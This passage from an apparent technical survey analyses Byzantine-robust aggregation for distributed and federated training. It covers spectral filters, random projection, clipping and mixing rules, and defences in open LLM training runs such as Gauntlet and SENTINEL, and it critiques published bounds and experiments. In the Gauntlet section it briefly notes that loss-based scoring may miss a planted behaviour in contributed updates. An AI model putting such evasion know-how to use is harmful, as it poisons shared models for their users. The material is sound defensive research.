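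The BERT timings are also puzzling. If the time grows like nd log d, BERT should take about 150 times as long as the image networks, but its reported time of 1.7 seconds is shorter than theirs. Fixed overheads may account for most of the time on the small networks, but it would still be hard to generate and use BERT's matrix A, which has 2.5 × 10¹¹ random entries, in 1.7 seconds.

### The bias bound

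The proof starts with a version of the filter that does not project. For ε up to 1/12, its expected bias is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ,

where σ² is the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors. The bound contains no d, but it is very large. It is 116σ at ε = 1/12, where CAF guarantees 0.81σ. It also moves the wrong way as ε changes. With 1% Byzantine machines it rises to 903σ, while CAF's bound falls to 0.25σ. For normal noise, the coordinate-wise median's worst bias does not reach 116σ until the model has about a million parameters.

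The factor 2/ε arises because step 5 uses distances, whereas the earlier filters use squared distances. In the earlier example with a million machines and false vectors 10 units out, the false vectors lie about 9 units from the average and the honest ones a mean of 1.17 units from it, while the largest distance is about 13.4. The first pass therefore removes about 67,000 false vectors and 78,000 honest ones. With squared distances, it would remove about 46,000 false vectors and only 10,000 honest ones.

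The total distance to the left of an average equals the total distance to the right, so if all the false vectors lie on one side, the honest vectors' distances add up to at least as much as theirs. The proof can guarantee that the filter removes at least as many false vectors as honest ones only when the honest vectors all lie on the other side, which happens only when the bias is already enormous. The filter still helps in the example, because removing 67% of the false vectors and 9% of the honest ones cuts the false fraction from 10% to about 4%.

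The stopping rule makes the loss of honest vectors worse. Every pass always removes the farthest vector, and with 100 machines this nearly always changes the top eigenvalue by more than one part in 100,000, so filtering continues. When nobody attacks, a pass removes about 29% of the vectors. The limit of (1 − 5ε)n should then end the filtering, but it is zero at ε = 0.2, the setting in the table above. The published steps, taken literally, would discard almost all the vectors, so the program used in the experiments may differ from them.

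An outside test gives some idea of how many clean participants RandEigen removes. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, simulated 30 participants fine-tuning language models with up to 410 million parameters. Some trained on watermarked text, which carries a hidden statistical signal, and the server used RandEigen to filter them out. It removed them more than 90% of the time, but about half of those it removed had clean data. The published rates imply that it removed roughly 4 of the 30 participants when 2 had watermarked text, 10 when 5 did, and 16 when 9 did.

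In another test by Huang and colleagues, every participant's text came from a language model and the watermark did not distort it. RandEigen therefore had nothing to find, but the rates imply that it discarded about 11 participants per round. Filtering still raised the final loss by at most 0.34% in the main experiments. Discarding honest vectors seems to do little harm when everyone has similar data. The watermarked participants did not try to hide, so the test does not measure security.

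### How projection hides an attack

The second half of the proof must show that filtering the short vectors works as well as filtering the original ones. Suppose again that the model has a million parameters, that there are far more machines than parameters, and that the honest vectors have variance 1 in every direction. A tenth of the vectors are false and lie 10 units out along a direction u. They raise the variance along u from 1 to 10, so a filter on the original vectors finds u immediately.

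Each coordinate of a short vector is a sum of all the original coordinates, multiplied by random numbers with variance 1/m. Its honest variance is therefore about

d · (1/m) = 1,000,000/1,382 ≈ 724.

Comparing lengths gives the same figure. An honest vector has a squared length of about a million, and the projection preserves this but spreads it over only 1,382 coordinates.

The covariance matrix of the honest short vectors is AᵀA. Its diagonal entries are all close to 724, and its off-diagonal entries are random numbers with a standard deviation of √d/m, or 0.72. There are so many of these that they add up to noticeable differences between directions. By random-matrix theory, the honest variance ranges from

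(√(d/m) − 1)² ≈ 671 to (√(d/m) + 1)² ≈ 779.

The projection turns u into Aᵀu, a vector of length about 1, so the false vectors still add a variance of about 9 in that direction. The total variance there is about 733, well inside the honest range. The top eigenvector of the short vectors is therefore a direction in which A happened to stretch the honest noise, and is almost unrelated to the attack. It starts to turn towards the attacker's direction only when the added variance exceeds about 1 + √(d/m), or 28.

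Knowing the right direction would not help much either. Along Aᵀu the honest vectors now have a standard deviation of 27, while the false ones are still 10 units out, so step 5 would remove a false vector only about 5% more often than an honest one. A filter that uses squared distances removes more false weight than honest weight only if the false vectors lie at least 90 units out, compared with 3.3 without the projection. The attacker can therefore cause a bias of 9 instead of 0.33.

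This loss grows with √(d/m), and m grows only with the logarithm of d. For a billion parameters, √(d/m) is 695. No fixed multiple of σ can limit the bias for every d, so the claim that RandEigen inherits a dimension-free bound cannot hold in general.

Lee and colleagues base that claim on expected values. They prove that mapping the projected eigenvector back to d dimensions gives u on average over all random matrices. But the server draws only one matrix, and in the example the mapped-back vector is 27 times as long as u and makes an angle of about 88 degrees with it. Their theorem on distances appears to account only for the part of each vector that lies along u. The rest of an honest vector has a length of about 1,000, and projection turns some of it into random error along the same line, with a standard deviation of 1,000/√1,382, which is the 27 calculated above. Even as stated, the theorem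 allows a removal probability to be off by more than 0.11 in up to 36% of cases for a million parameters.

*How to reduce dimension with PCA and random projections?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives exact results for this kind of loss in a table of signal plus independent noise. Its projections combine data points, but because the noise is equal in every entry, the results also hold for projections that combine coordinates. A projection onto m perpendicular directions multiplies the signal's strength by √(m/d), so the 10 units shrink to 0.37 against noise of 1. Yang and colleagues also find that perpendicular directions are more accurate than independent random entries such as those in A. In the example, perpendicular directions would make the honest variance equal in all directions, so the attacker's direction would again have the largest variance, but the distances along it would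 still overlap.

### When the loss is small

The example assumes more machines than parameters. With few machines, sampling noise already raises the top eigenvalue of the original vectors, so projection raises it less. The table shows the top eigenvalue of the honest machines' vectors for a million parameters and 1,382 projected dimensions.

| Honest machines | Original vectors | Short vectors | Factor by which the guarantee weakens |
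|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,201 | 16,100 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 121 | 1,360 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 800 | 14 |
| No limit | 1 | 779 | 28 |

The factors are close to those in the earlier table for blocks of 1,000 coordinates. They slightly favor projection because they assume that the error in the final average keeps its length when projected, which is certain only if there are fewer machines than projected dimensions.

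With 100 machines, random projection barely weakens the worst-case guarantee, but it makes milder attacks harder to detect. If 10 of the 100 vectors are noise plus a shift in a common direction, the shift stands out in the original vectors once it exceeds about 33 units, but in the projected vectors only once it exceeds about 173.

The loss is also small if the honest vectors vary in only a few directions. If they have variance 1 in each of r directions and none elsewhere, the top eigenvalue after projection is about (1 + √(r/m))². This is 1.6 for 100 directions, so an added variance of 9 stands out. It is 13.6 for 10,000 directions and 779, as before, for a million.

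The stable rank of a table of gradients is its total variance divided by its top eigenvalue. Cohen, Nelson and Woodruff (2015) prove in *Optimal approximate matrix product in terms of stable rank* that projecting to order (stable rank)/η² dimensions is enough to preserve the top eigenvalue to within a relative error η. No random projection chosen without looking at the data can do better in general, so a number of dimensions that depends only on log d is too small when the stable rank is large. But the stable rank of n vectors is below n, so a few thousand dimensions are plenty for 20 machines.

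Which case applies depends on how real gradients vary, and the literature on these defences contains few measurements of this. The gradients should vary in few directions when machines differ mainly in how often each class occurs in their data, because each machine's exact gradient is then a weighted average of the class gradients. With ten classes, such averages vary in at most nine directions. Sampling noise adds more directions. Noise that participants add for privacy, as in CAFCOR, is equal in all directions by design, which is the worst case for a projection.

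### Does projection save computation?

With few machines, random projection adds more computation than it saves. Multiplying n vectors by A takes ndm multiplications, which is 2 × 10¹⁴ for 100 machines and a billion parameters. Computing all the inner products takes 10¹³ and gives the exact top eigenvector. Projection needs fewer multiplications than inner products only if n is larger than m, so it starts to reduce computation at one or two thousand machines, where the loss in the guarantee becomes serious.

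Power iteration on the original vectors is another exact alternative. Each pass takes about 60nd multiplications, so for a billion parameters, 35 passes take as many multiplications as the projection. RandEigen can therefore save time only if an attacker forces many passes.

The subsampled randomized Hadamard transform is a faster projection. It flips the signs of random coordinates, mixes all the coordinates with a fast rotation and keeps a random sample of the results. This takes about d log d operations per vector, or 3 × 10¹² for 100 machines and a billion parameters, which is fewer than the inner products need. Yang and colleagues also found it more accurate than a matrix of independent entries. It would be the better choice if there were a reason to project.

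### Projection before distance-based rules

*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to speed up rules based on distances between vectors, such as Krum and the geometric median. Its method, Projected Dimensionality Reduction, runs the rule on the shorter, projected vectors to get a weight for each machine, then applies these weights to the original vectors. It cannot speed up the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, because every projected coordinate mixes all the original ones.

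These rules use only distances, so projection does them little harm. Their guarantees depend on the total variance, which projection preserves. Because of this dependence, the guarantees already contain the factor of √d that spectral filtering is meant to avoid. If projection changes the squared length of every combination of the received vectors by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η, the bound on the squared bias grows by a factor of (1 + η)/(1 − η).

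For this to hold throughout T rounds with a failure probability p, Zuo and colleagues require

m ≥ (18/η²) · (n + 2 ln(2T/p)).

Unlike RandEigen's formula, this one grows with the number of machines and does not contain d. It would also apply to a spectral filter, because the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are squared lengths of such combinations. With 100 machines, 100 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, η = 1/2 requires about 8,600 dimensions, several times as many as RandEigen uses.

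The experiments used 50 machines and m = 4,096, for which the formula gives an η of about 0.55. The bound on the squared bias then grows by a factor of about 3.5, which hardly fits the description of the speed-up as "almost for free". Limiting the increase to 20% would take about 152,000 dimensions. In the experiments, projection did less harm than the bound allows. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed no clear trend between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, although the theorem gives no guarantee at 1,024. Projection reduced accuracy most clearly for Bulyan, a rule that applies a trimmed mean to vectors chosen by Krum. On the image dataset TinyImageNet with 30% Byzantine machines, it lowered Bulyan's accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points under three of the four attacks.

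The reported speed-ups are large but hard to reconcile with the number of operations. On CIFAR-10, Krum took about 8 seconds on the original vectors and 0.07 on the short ones. Even though seven eighths of the entries in the projection matrix are zero, projection takes 512 multiplications per coordinate of each vector, while computing Krum's inner products from the original vectors takes 50. The 8-second run probably compared the vectors one pair at a time instead of multiplying matrices.

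Projection makes more sense where each operation on the long vectors is resource-intensive. In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), two servers hold the participants' models as secret shares, so that neither can read them, and every comparison requires a cryptographic protocol. The servers generate the same projection matrix from a shared random seed and use it to shorten the models before filtering them. A random matrix works here because the servers can choose it without learning anything about the data.

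### Frequent Directions and Spectral Sentinel

A sketch can also reduce the number of vectors while keeping the number of coordinates in each. *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2012) introduced one such method, Frequent Directions, adapted from an algorithm for finding the most common items in a stream. The server keeps a table with room for ℓ vectors. When the table is full, the server replaces the vectors with perpendicular ones that have the same sum of squares along every direction. It then subtracts the same amount from all their squared lengths, which reduces the shortest ones to zero and makes room for new vectors.

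With variances measured around the mean, the sketch underestimates the variance in any direction by at most the total variance divided by ℓ. *Frequent Directions* (2015) tightens this bound to the variance outside the k strongest directions, divided by ℓ − k, for any k below ℓ. Strong common directions therefore do not harm the estimate, but noise in all directions does. With a million parameters, variance 1 in every direction and ℓ = 512, the bound allows an error of about 1,950, so the sketch can again miss an added variance of 9. The sketch stores ℓd numbers, and the 2015 paper proves that no method with the same guarantee can use substantially less memory.

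*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) combines this sketch with a test from random-matrix theory. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the eigenvalues of pure noise spread out. The server compares the eigenvalues of the received gradients with this law and looks for Byzantine machines if the overall fit is poor or too many eigenvalues lie beyond the edge of the predicted range. It then averages the remaining gradients. Mishra reports an average accuracy of 78.4% over 12 attacks with 40% Byzantine machines, compared with 63.4% for the best alternative.

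There are strong reasons to doubt that this solves the problem for large models:

- The abstract speaks of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest experiment has 345 million.
- That experiment has 64 machines and a sketch with room for 512 vectors. All the vectors fit into the table, so the sketch compresses nothing, and a 64-by-64 matrix of inner products would contain the same eigenvalues.
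- After sketching, the published algorithm still computes a d-by-d covariance matrix. The paper puts the size of the full matrix at 28 gigabytes for 345 million parameters, but it would take about 480 petabytes.
- The law requires independent noise of equal variance. Mishra assumes only a limit on each coordinate's variance, which allows all the coordinates to move together, and gives only a sketch of the proof.
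- The paper states that no method can detect attacks once σ²f² reaches 0.25, where f measures the number of Byzantine machines. Multiplying every gradient by 10 makes σ² a hundred times larger and changes nothing about the problem, so no such universal limit can exist.

The results also look odd. Ten of the 11 rival methods share just three average accuracies, identical to a tenth of a per cent, which independent training runs would be unlikely to produce. Mishra also reports that gradients have an effective rank below 128 in convolutional networks and above 200 in transformers. These figures would help judge random projection, but the 64 vectors from one round vary in at most 63 directions around their mean, so the transformer figure cannot describe them. Mishra reports that the detection rate fell to 73.2% against Byzantine machines that coordinate on a few directions in selected layers.

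### Directions learned from earlier rounds

*SpectralKrum* replaces the random matrix with directions learned from earlier training rounds. The server stores the aggregated vectors of the last 50 rounds and finds the main directions in which they vary. It projects the new vectors onto these directions and uses Krum to choose among the projections. It then drops any chosen vector whose component outside these directions is larger than the 98th percentile for the stored vectors.

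This avoids the problem in the calculation above, since the projection discards most of the honest noise instead of compressing it into fewer coordinates. The method scales linearly in d, but for a billion parameters the stored vectors take up 200 gigabytes. The limit may also be too strict for ordinary honest vectors, because it is based on past averages, which are less noisy than the vectors that went into them. If no vector passes, the server uses the one with the smallest component outside the subspace.

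An attacker can respond by staying within the learned directions or by shifting them gradually over many rounds. In tests on CIFAR-10, with data that differed strongly between machines, *SpectralKrum* was competitive with eight other rules against both strategies. The paper reports no consistent advantage when machines trained on wrong labels or when the false vectors stayed within the normal spread of the honest ones. It assumes that aggregated vectors from successive rounds lie near a space of few dimensions, which implies little about how the honest vectors scatter within one round.

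### Sampling coordinates

DnC, discussed in the section on blocks, uses the sketch that requires the least computation, a random sample of the coordinates. If an attack is spread evenly over all coordinates, sampling has the same effect as projecting onto perpendicular directions. If the server samples 1,000 of a million coordinates, a shift of 10 units shrinks to 0.32, while the honest noise still has variance 1 in every direction.

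An attack concentrated in a few coordinates can escape detection. If the false vectors differ from honest ones in only 100 of the million coordinates, the sample misses all 100 about 90% of the time. Zuo and colleagues make this objection to DnC. A dense projection avoids this weakness because every original coordinate contributes to every projected one. If the server draws a new sample each round, it will eventually include the right coordinates, but by then the attack has moved the model in every round that missed them.

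## What do cheaper rules without spectral analysis give up?

Most alternatives to spectral filtering evaluate each vector by its distance from a reference point or from other vectors, without searching for a direction in which many vectors are shifted together. Their guarantees therefore depend on the total variance of the honest vectors, and noise in all the other directions can mask false vectors that share a direction.

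### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed **centred clipping** in 2021, together with worker momentum. The server starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's output. It shortens every difference gᵢ − v that is longer than a radius τ, then averages the differences:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

The four machines from the first section send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and a false −23. With v = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, their differences from v are −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and −23.9. The rule shortens the last one to −0.5 and adds the average difference to v, which gives 0.9 − 0.2/4 = 0.85. The output would be the same if the false value were minus a billion. The honest average is 1, and the plain average of all four is −5.

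Each step measures n distances and adds up n vectors, which takes O(nd) time. For 100 machines and a billion parameters, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, a fiftieth of the number needed to compute the matrix of inner products. One step per round is often enough in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues say the rule is also compatible with secure aggregation, in which the server sees only the sum of the participants' vectors, whereas an ordinary filter needs the individual vectors or their inner products.

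### How the dimension returns

Suppose again that a model has a million parameters, ε is 0.1, and honest vectors have variance 1 in every direction. Each honest vector is then about 1,000 away from the honest mean. If τ is 100 and v starts at the honest mean, the false vectors can shift the output by at most ετ = 10 in one round.

But the next round starts from the shifted output. The rule also shortens the honest differences to a tenth of their length, so together they undo only about 9% of the shift per round. If the false vectors keep pushing in the same direction and the true gradient stays constant, the bias reaches about 68 after ten rounds and approaches 112, which is 0.11√d, the same as for the geometric median. A smaller radius only delays this bias, and it also makes the output slower to follow real changes in the gradient.

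The theorem from 2021 covers ε up to 0.1. After l steps, the expected squared bias is at most

3 · (9.7ε)^l · (squared starting distance) + 4000 · ερ²,

where ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, which is twice the total variance. In the example, the last term allows a bias of about 28,000. Karimireddy and colleagues made no attempt to find small constants. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove a much better limit for a suitable radius:

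bias² ≤ 4ε/(1 − 2√(ε(1 − ε))) · total variance.

For ε = 0.1 the factor is 1, so the limit is √d, or 1,000. CAF, the spectral filter without a threshold, guarantees 0.92 when there are far more machines than parameters. With 100 honest machines its guarantee is about 93, and with 18 it is about 217. Clipping therefore gives up much more when there are many machines than when there are few.

### What momentum adds

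Worker momentum reduces the noise in honest vectors. With α = 0.1, they lie about 229 from their mean instead of 1,000, and the bias that false vectors can build up under clipping falls from 112 to 26. The filter's bound shrinks by the same factor, so momentum leaves the ratio between the two rules unchanged.

In the convergence theorem for momentum, the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/n + cε, where c is the constant from the clipping bound. With 25 machines, ε = 0.1 and c = 4,000, this number is about 10,000 times what it would be without Byzantine machines. The limit proved by Wang and colleagues would reduce this factor to about 14.

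Clipping did far better in practice than its constants suggest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, usually five of them Byzantine. Clipping with momentum had the best accuracy in almost every test, and clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000 all gave good accuracy.

Clipping also works when some honest vectors are unusual. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports training on MNIST digits with different digits on different machines. In one test all machines were honest, but each digit was rarer than the one before. In the other, five of 25 machines ran the **mimic attack**, in which they all copy the vectors of one honest machine. No rule can tell a copy from the original, so the attack gives that machine's data too much influence.

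| Rule | Accuracy, rare digits, no attack | Accuracy, mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |

Rules that return a typical vector ignore the machines with rare digits, while clipping keeps the direction of every vector. CAF can also ignore rare values, as the medians do. In the earlier example, where nine tenths of the honest values are 0 and one tenth are 10/3, CAF returned 0 instead of the mean, 1/3. Clipping that starts from 0 with a radius of at least 10/3 returns the mean exactly.

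### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Some methods, such as **bucketing** from the 2020 paper, prepare the vectors for another rule. Bucketing shuffles the vectors, averages them in groups of s and passes on the n/s averages. This takes only O(nd) time and leaves Krum with fewer pairs to compare. The averages have 1/s of the variance, but the false fraction can rise from ε to sε, as with the random groups described earlier. In tests with 20 machines, Wang and colleagues found that rules with bucketing failed once more than four machines were Byzantine. This would be expected with groups of two, because five false vectors can spoil five of the ten groups.

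**Nearest-neighbour mixing**, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each vector with the average of the (1 − ε)n vectors closest to it, counting itself. If the next rule alone has a squared bias of at most κ times the total variance, mixing changes κ to at most

8ε/(1 − ε) · (κ + 1).

For the geometric median, this lowers κ from 4.1 to 0.41 when ε = 0.01 but raises it slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, when ε = 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only when Byzantine machines are rare.

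The experiments are more favourable than the theorem. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 machines, four of them Byzantine, and the data differed extremely from one machine to another. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy over five attacks. Without Byzantine machines, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
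| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Allouah and colleagues report that mixing takes O(n²d) operations and stress that, unlike spectral methods, it stays linear in d. But a server can run a spectral filter exactly from inner products that also take n²d operations to compute. Mixing then needs nearly as many additions again to form the mixed vectors, so a server with enough compute for mixing also has enough to filter whole vectors.

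### Ignoring distant vectors

Even a wildly wrong vector still shifts the output after clipping. Wang and colleagues criticise clipping for this and propose the **truncated-quadratic rule**, which ignores any vector farther than τ from the current guess. In the example with four machines, this rule drops the −23 and settles after a few steps at the honest average of 1, while clipping settles at 0.83.

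They also calculate that, with the clipping radius from their theorem, false vectors all far out in one direction still cause a squared bias of ε/(1 − 2ε) times the total variance. For ε = 0.1 and a million parameters, each with variance 1, the bias is 354.

That figure, ε/(1 − 2ε), is also the lower limit for every rule from the first section, so some attack can do as much harm to the truncated-quadratic rule. The radius in the theorem is √((1 − ε)/ε) times the honest vectors' typical distance from their mean, or about 3,000 in the example. False vectors just inside this radius count in full and shift the output by 300. The new rule protects against careless attackers and broken machines, but it hardly weakens an attacker who knows the radius.

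The accuracy figures fit this account. Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 machines, five of them Byzantine, after sorting half the data by digit. They tested an equivalent form of clipping that minimises the Huber loss, which is quadratic up to τ and linear beyond it. *A Little Is Enough* and the mimic attack use false vectors of ordinary length. Bit-flipping reverses the gradient, and the last attack sends a large multiple of the honest average.

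| Rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Mimic | Bit-flipping | Large multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic | 95.0% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Clipping (Huber) | 95.9% | 96.5% | 9.8% | 32.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 93.4% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 88.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.1% | 94.3% | 91.6% | 87.9% |

The truncated-quadratic rule does clearly better against the last two attacks and slightly worse than clipping against the first two. With seven Byzantine machines, *A Little Is Enough* lowers its accuracy to 91.5%, compared with 94.3% for clipping.

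Clipping's collapse under bit-flipping looks surprising given the 2021 results. One explanation is that five Byzantine machines out of 20 can cause a bias equal to 71% of the honest vectors' typical distance from their mean. When machines hold different data, momentum cannot reduce that distance much, and the bias can exceed the true gradient. The choice of radius is probably not the whole explanation. A very small radius would halve the bias, but the geometric median, which behaves like clipping with a tiny radius, also fell to 21.6%.

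Wang and colleagues prove that their rule tolerates any ε below one half, even with unequal data, if the differences between honest gradients stay within a fixed bound. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that this kind of assumption excludes even least-squares regression. Under the looser assumption described earlier, which lets the differences grow with the gradient, no rule can tolerate an ε above 1/(2 + B²).

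### The Flag Aggregator

*Flag Aggregator* (Almasi, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule for training with faulty machines and noisy data that does use spectral analysis, but for the opposite purpose. A spectral filter treats high variance along a direction as a possible sign of corruption, whereas the Flag Aggregator looks for a few directions that describe most of the vectors well and discards everything outside them.

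Let Y be a d-by-m table whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The share of a vector's squared length that lies within these directions is ‖Yᵀgᵢ‖²/‖gᵢ‖². The server chooses Y to minimise

Σ √(1 − ‖Yᵀgᵢ‖²/‖gᵢ‖²)

plus a penalty term, then projects all the vectors onto the chosen directions and averages them. It finds Y by repeated singular value decompositions of the d-by-n table of gradients. Each takes O(n²d) time when n is smaller than d, so the method is no cheaper than filtering with inner products. Almasi and colleagues report accuracy about 20% better than that of existing rules on standard datasets.

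The formula offers little protection against a deliberate attacker. The share does not depend on a vector's sign or length, so a false vector equal to −1,000 times the honest mean fits the chosen directions as well as the mean does. The published algorithm then averages the projections at full length, so this one vector can reverse the output. For a model with one parameter, the rule is the plain average. The rule would need a separate limit on length, and even then false vectors that agree on a direction could get that direction included in Y.

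### A small trusted dataset

A server that has a few examples of its own can compute a trusted gradient and compare the received vectors with it. This works even if most machines are Byzantine, because the server can use the trusted gradient to choose between conflicting groups of vectors. One method keeps the vectors closest to the trusted gradient. Another, Zeno, gives high scores to vectors that point the same way as the trusted gradient and are not too long.

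The trusted gradient is noisy. If gradients of single examples have variance 1 in each of d = 1,000,000 directions, the average of 50 of them lies about √(1,000,000/50) ≈ 141 from the true gradient. Rules that compare gradients with this average therefore have a factor of √d in their error.

Liu, Huang and colleagues remove this factor in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* by combining trusted data with a spectral filter. The server filters the received vectors until only a few directions still have suspiciously large variance. It uses the trusted gradient in those directions and the average of the remaining vectors in all others. The trusted gradient has little noise in so few directions. The theorem again requires a number of machines proportional to d.

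Their experiments compare spectral and non-spectral rules almost directly, since all the methods had the same 50 trusted examples. With 500 machines, 400 of them Byzantine, the methods performed almost equally on a regression with 20 parameters. The spectral method did better with 50 parameters, and its lead was clearer with 100. It also did better on MNIST with a small network of about 25,000 parameters, though its lead there was slight when only 100 machines were Byzantine.

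The test used only random noise and reversed gradients as false vectors, and neither is designed to defeat a particular rule. The theorem requires the server to reserve more than 40 directions for the trusted gradient when four fifths of the machines are Byzantine, but Liu and colleagues used five. They also left out Krum, the medians and ordinary spectral filters because these have no access to trusted data.

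### Sending a few numbers instead of a gradient

In zeroth-order training, no machine sends a gradient. All machines generate the same random direction z from a shared seed, measure the loss a small step h forwards and backwards along it, and send

(L(θ + hz) − L(θ − hz))/(2h),

which is approximately z · g. The server combines these numbers and moves the parameters along z by the result. With r random directions per round, each machine sends r numbers instead of d. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, use this to keep communication affordable in a protocol that hides the participants' vectors from the server. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to classify film reviews. Under *A Little Is Enough*, nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum achieved accuracy comparable with the best existing methods.

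The server compares only lists of r numbers, so even a full covariance matrix is tiny, but the error still grows with the dimension because each number mixes the noise of all d coordinates. If the honest gradients have variance 1 in a million directions, z · g has a standard deviation of about 1,000, and with ε = 0.1 the median of the received numbers can be off by 140. The Byzantine machines know z, so in every round they can choose the sign that moves the model towards their target. On average they push it about 112 units in that direction, again 0.11√d. Zeroth-order messages are a kind of random projection and lose the same information. The loss is smaller if fine-tuning gradients vary in only a few directions.

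### Does a better mean give a better model?

Karimireddy and colleagues doubted that better guarantees for estimating a mean lead to better training, and their results support this doubt. A rule whose proven bias could be very large trained well under the attacks known at the time, and the plain average beat both medians and Krum under the mimic attack. Training needs updates that lower the loss, and many errors in the estimated mean hardly affect the loss.

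Some attacks, however, are designed to exploit the bias that a rule lets through. One of them, HiDRA, defeated block-wise filters but not RandEigen, which protected the model by removing the bias, although HiDRA was not designed to attack RandEigen.

None of these experiments compares clipping with spectral filtering. The 2021 clipping experiments and those of Wang and colleagues included no spectral filter, and Liu and colleagues left out clipping. A fair test would use momentum with both rules and a separate attack designed against each. It would also need hundreds of machines, because with 18 honest machines the total variance is at most 17 times the top eigenvalue, so the two kinds of guarantee differ by at most a factor of about four, apart from constants.

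Until someone runs such a test, the doubt seems reasonable for small groups of machines with similar data and steady momentum. It is harder to defend for large groups facing an attacker who knows the rule, because the possible bias is far greater there and HiDRA has shown that bias alone can ruin a model.

### What open training runs use

The simplest defence is to choose the participants. Only approved contributors could join the training of INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, two language models trained over the internet. Runs open to anyone have mostly relied on testing contributions and paying for good ones.

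Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system called **Gauntlet**, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. A validator applies a participant's vector Δ to the model on a trial basis and measures how much the loss falls:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ),

where β is a small step size. It tests about five participants per round and keeps a running ranking. It also compares the improvement on data assigned to the participant with that on other data, to catch people who copy someone else's work. The 15 highest-ranked participants contribute to the update. The system rescales their vectors to equal length, averages them and keeps only the sign of each coordinate.

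This trusted-data method measures harm to the loss directly. For small steps, the score depends only on the part of Δ along the gradient. A shift at right angles to the gradient hardly changes the score, so the test may miss a planted behaviour that ordinary text does not trigger.

Giving every vector the same length would not by itself stop an attack. Suppose the true gradient has length 100 and the noise in each vector has length 1,000. After rescaling to length 1, honest vectors have an average component of only about 0.1 along the gradient. If a tenth of the vectors point exactly opposite the gradient, they contribute −0.1 to the overall average and the honest ones contribute +0.09, so the update reverses. The loss test should catch vectors this harmful, but Lidin and colleagues admit that a participant can send a bad vector before its ranking falls.

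Lidin and colleagues passed over more elaborate Byzantine-robust methods because many "introduce significant overhead or slow down convergence". The objection about overhead does not apply to filtering with inner products. For Covenant-72B, their 2026 run that again used Gauntlet, computing all the inner products of 20 vectors would take about 3 × 10¹³ multiplications. Running the model once on a single text of 2,048 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, and every score requires at least two such runs. The filter can do little with 20 vectors and 72 billion parameters, which is a stronger reason to skip it.

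Other projects split the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, in which validators continually measure each participant's contribution and pay accordingly. *Go With The Flow* (2025) handles machines that crash but not ones that send false results. It describes research on Byzantine machines in the training of large language models as "non-existent", although Gauntlet had appeared four months earlier.

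*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains why robust averaging does not fit this arrangement well. A false result enters the next machine's calculation before any averaging, and later layers can amplify it until honest machines appear malicious. *SENTINEL* instead routes all traffic through trusted verifiers. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals at its point in the model and compares every new signal with it, using four measures of distance. A machine is removed after too many small deviations, or immediately after a very large one.

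Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 176 machines, and their method caught most of the damaging attacks. Weak attacks sometimes went undetected but did less harm. The method assumes honest machines in the first and last layers and an initial period without attackers. Like clipping, it compares each signal with a reference and does not look for a direction that several machines share.

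In 2026, the same company's Agora system trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines that joined and left freely over 40 days. According to Avraham and colleagues, a central service called the Authorizer admits each machine and verifies its software package to prevent malicious behaviour. Machines that hold the same layers then periodically average a small part of their weights. Verifying the software makes it harder for a participant to run a modified program, but it cannot detect a faulty processor that miscalculates while running the correct one.
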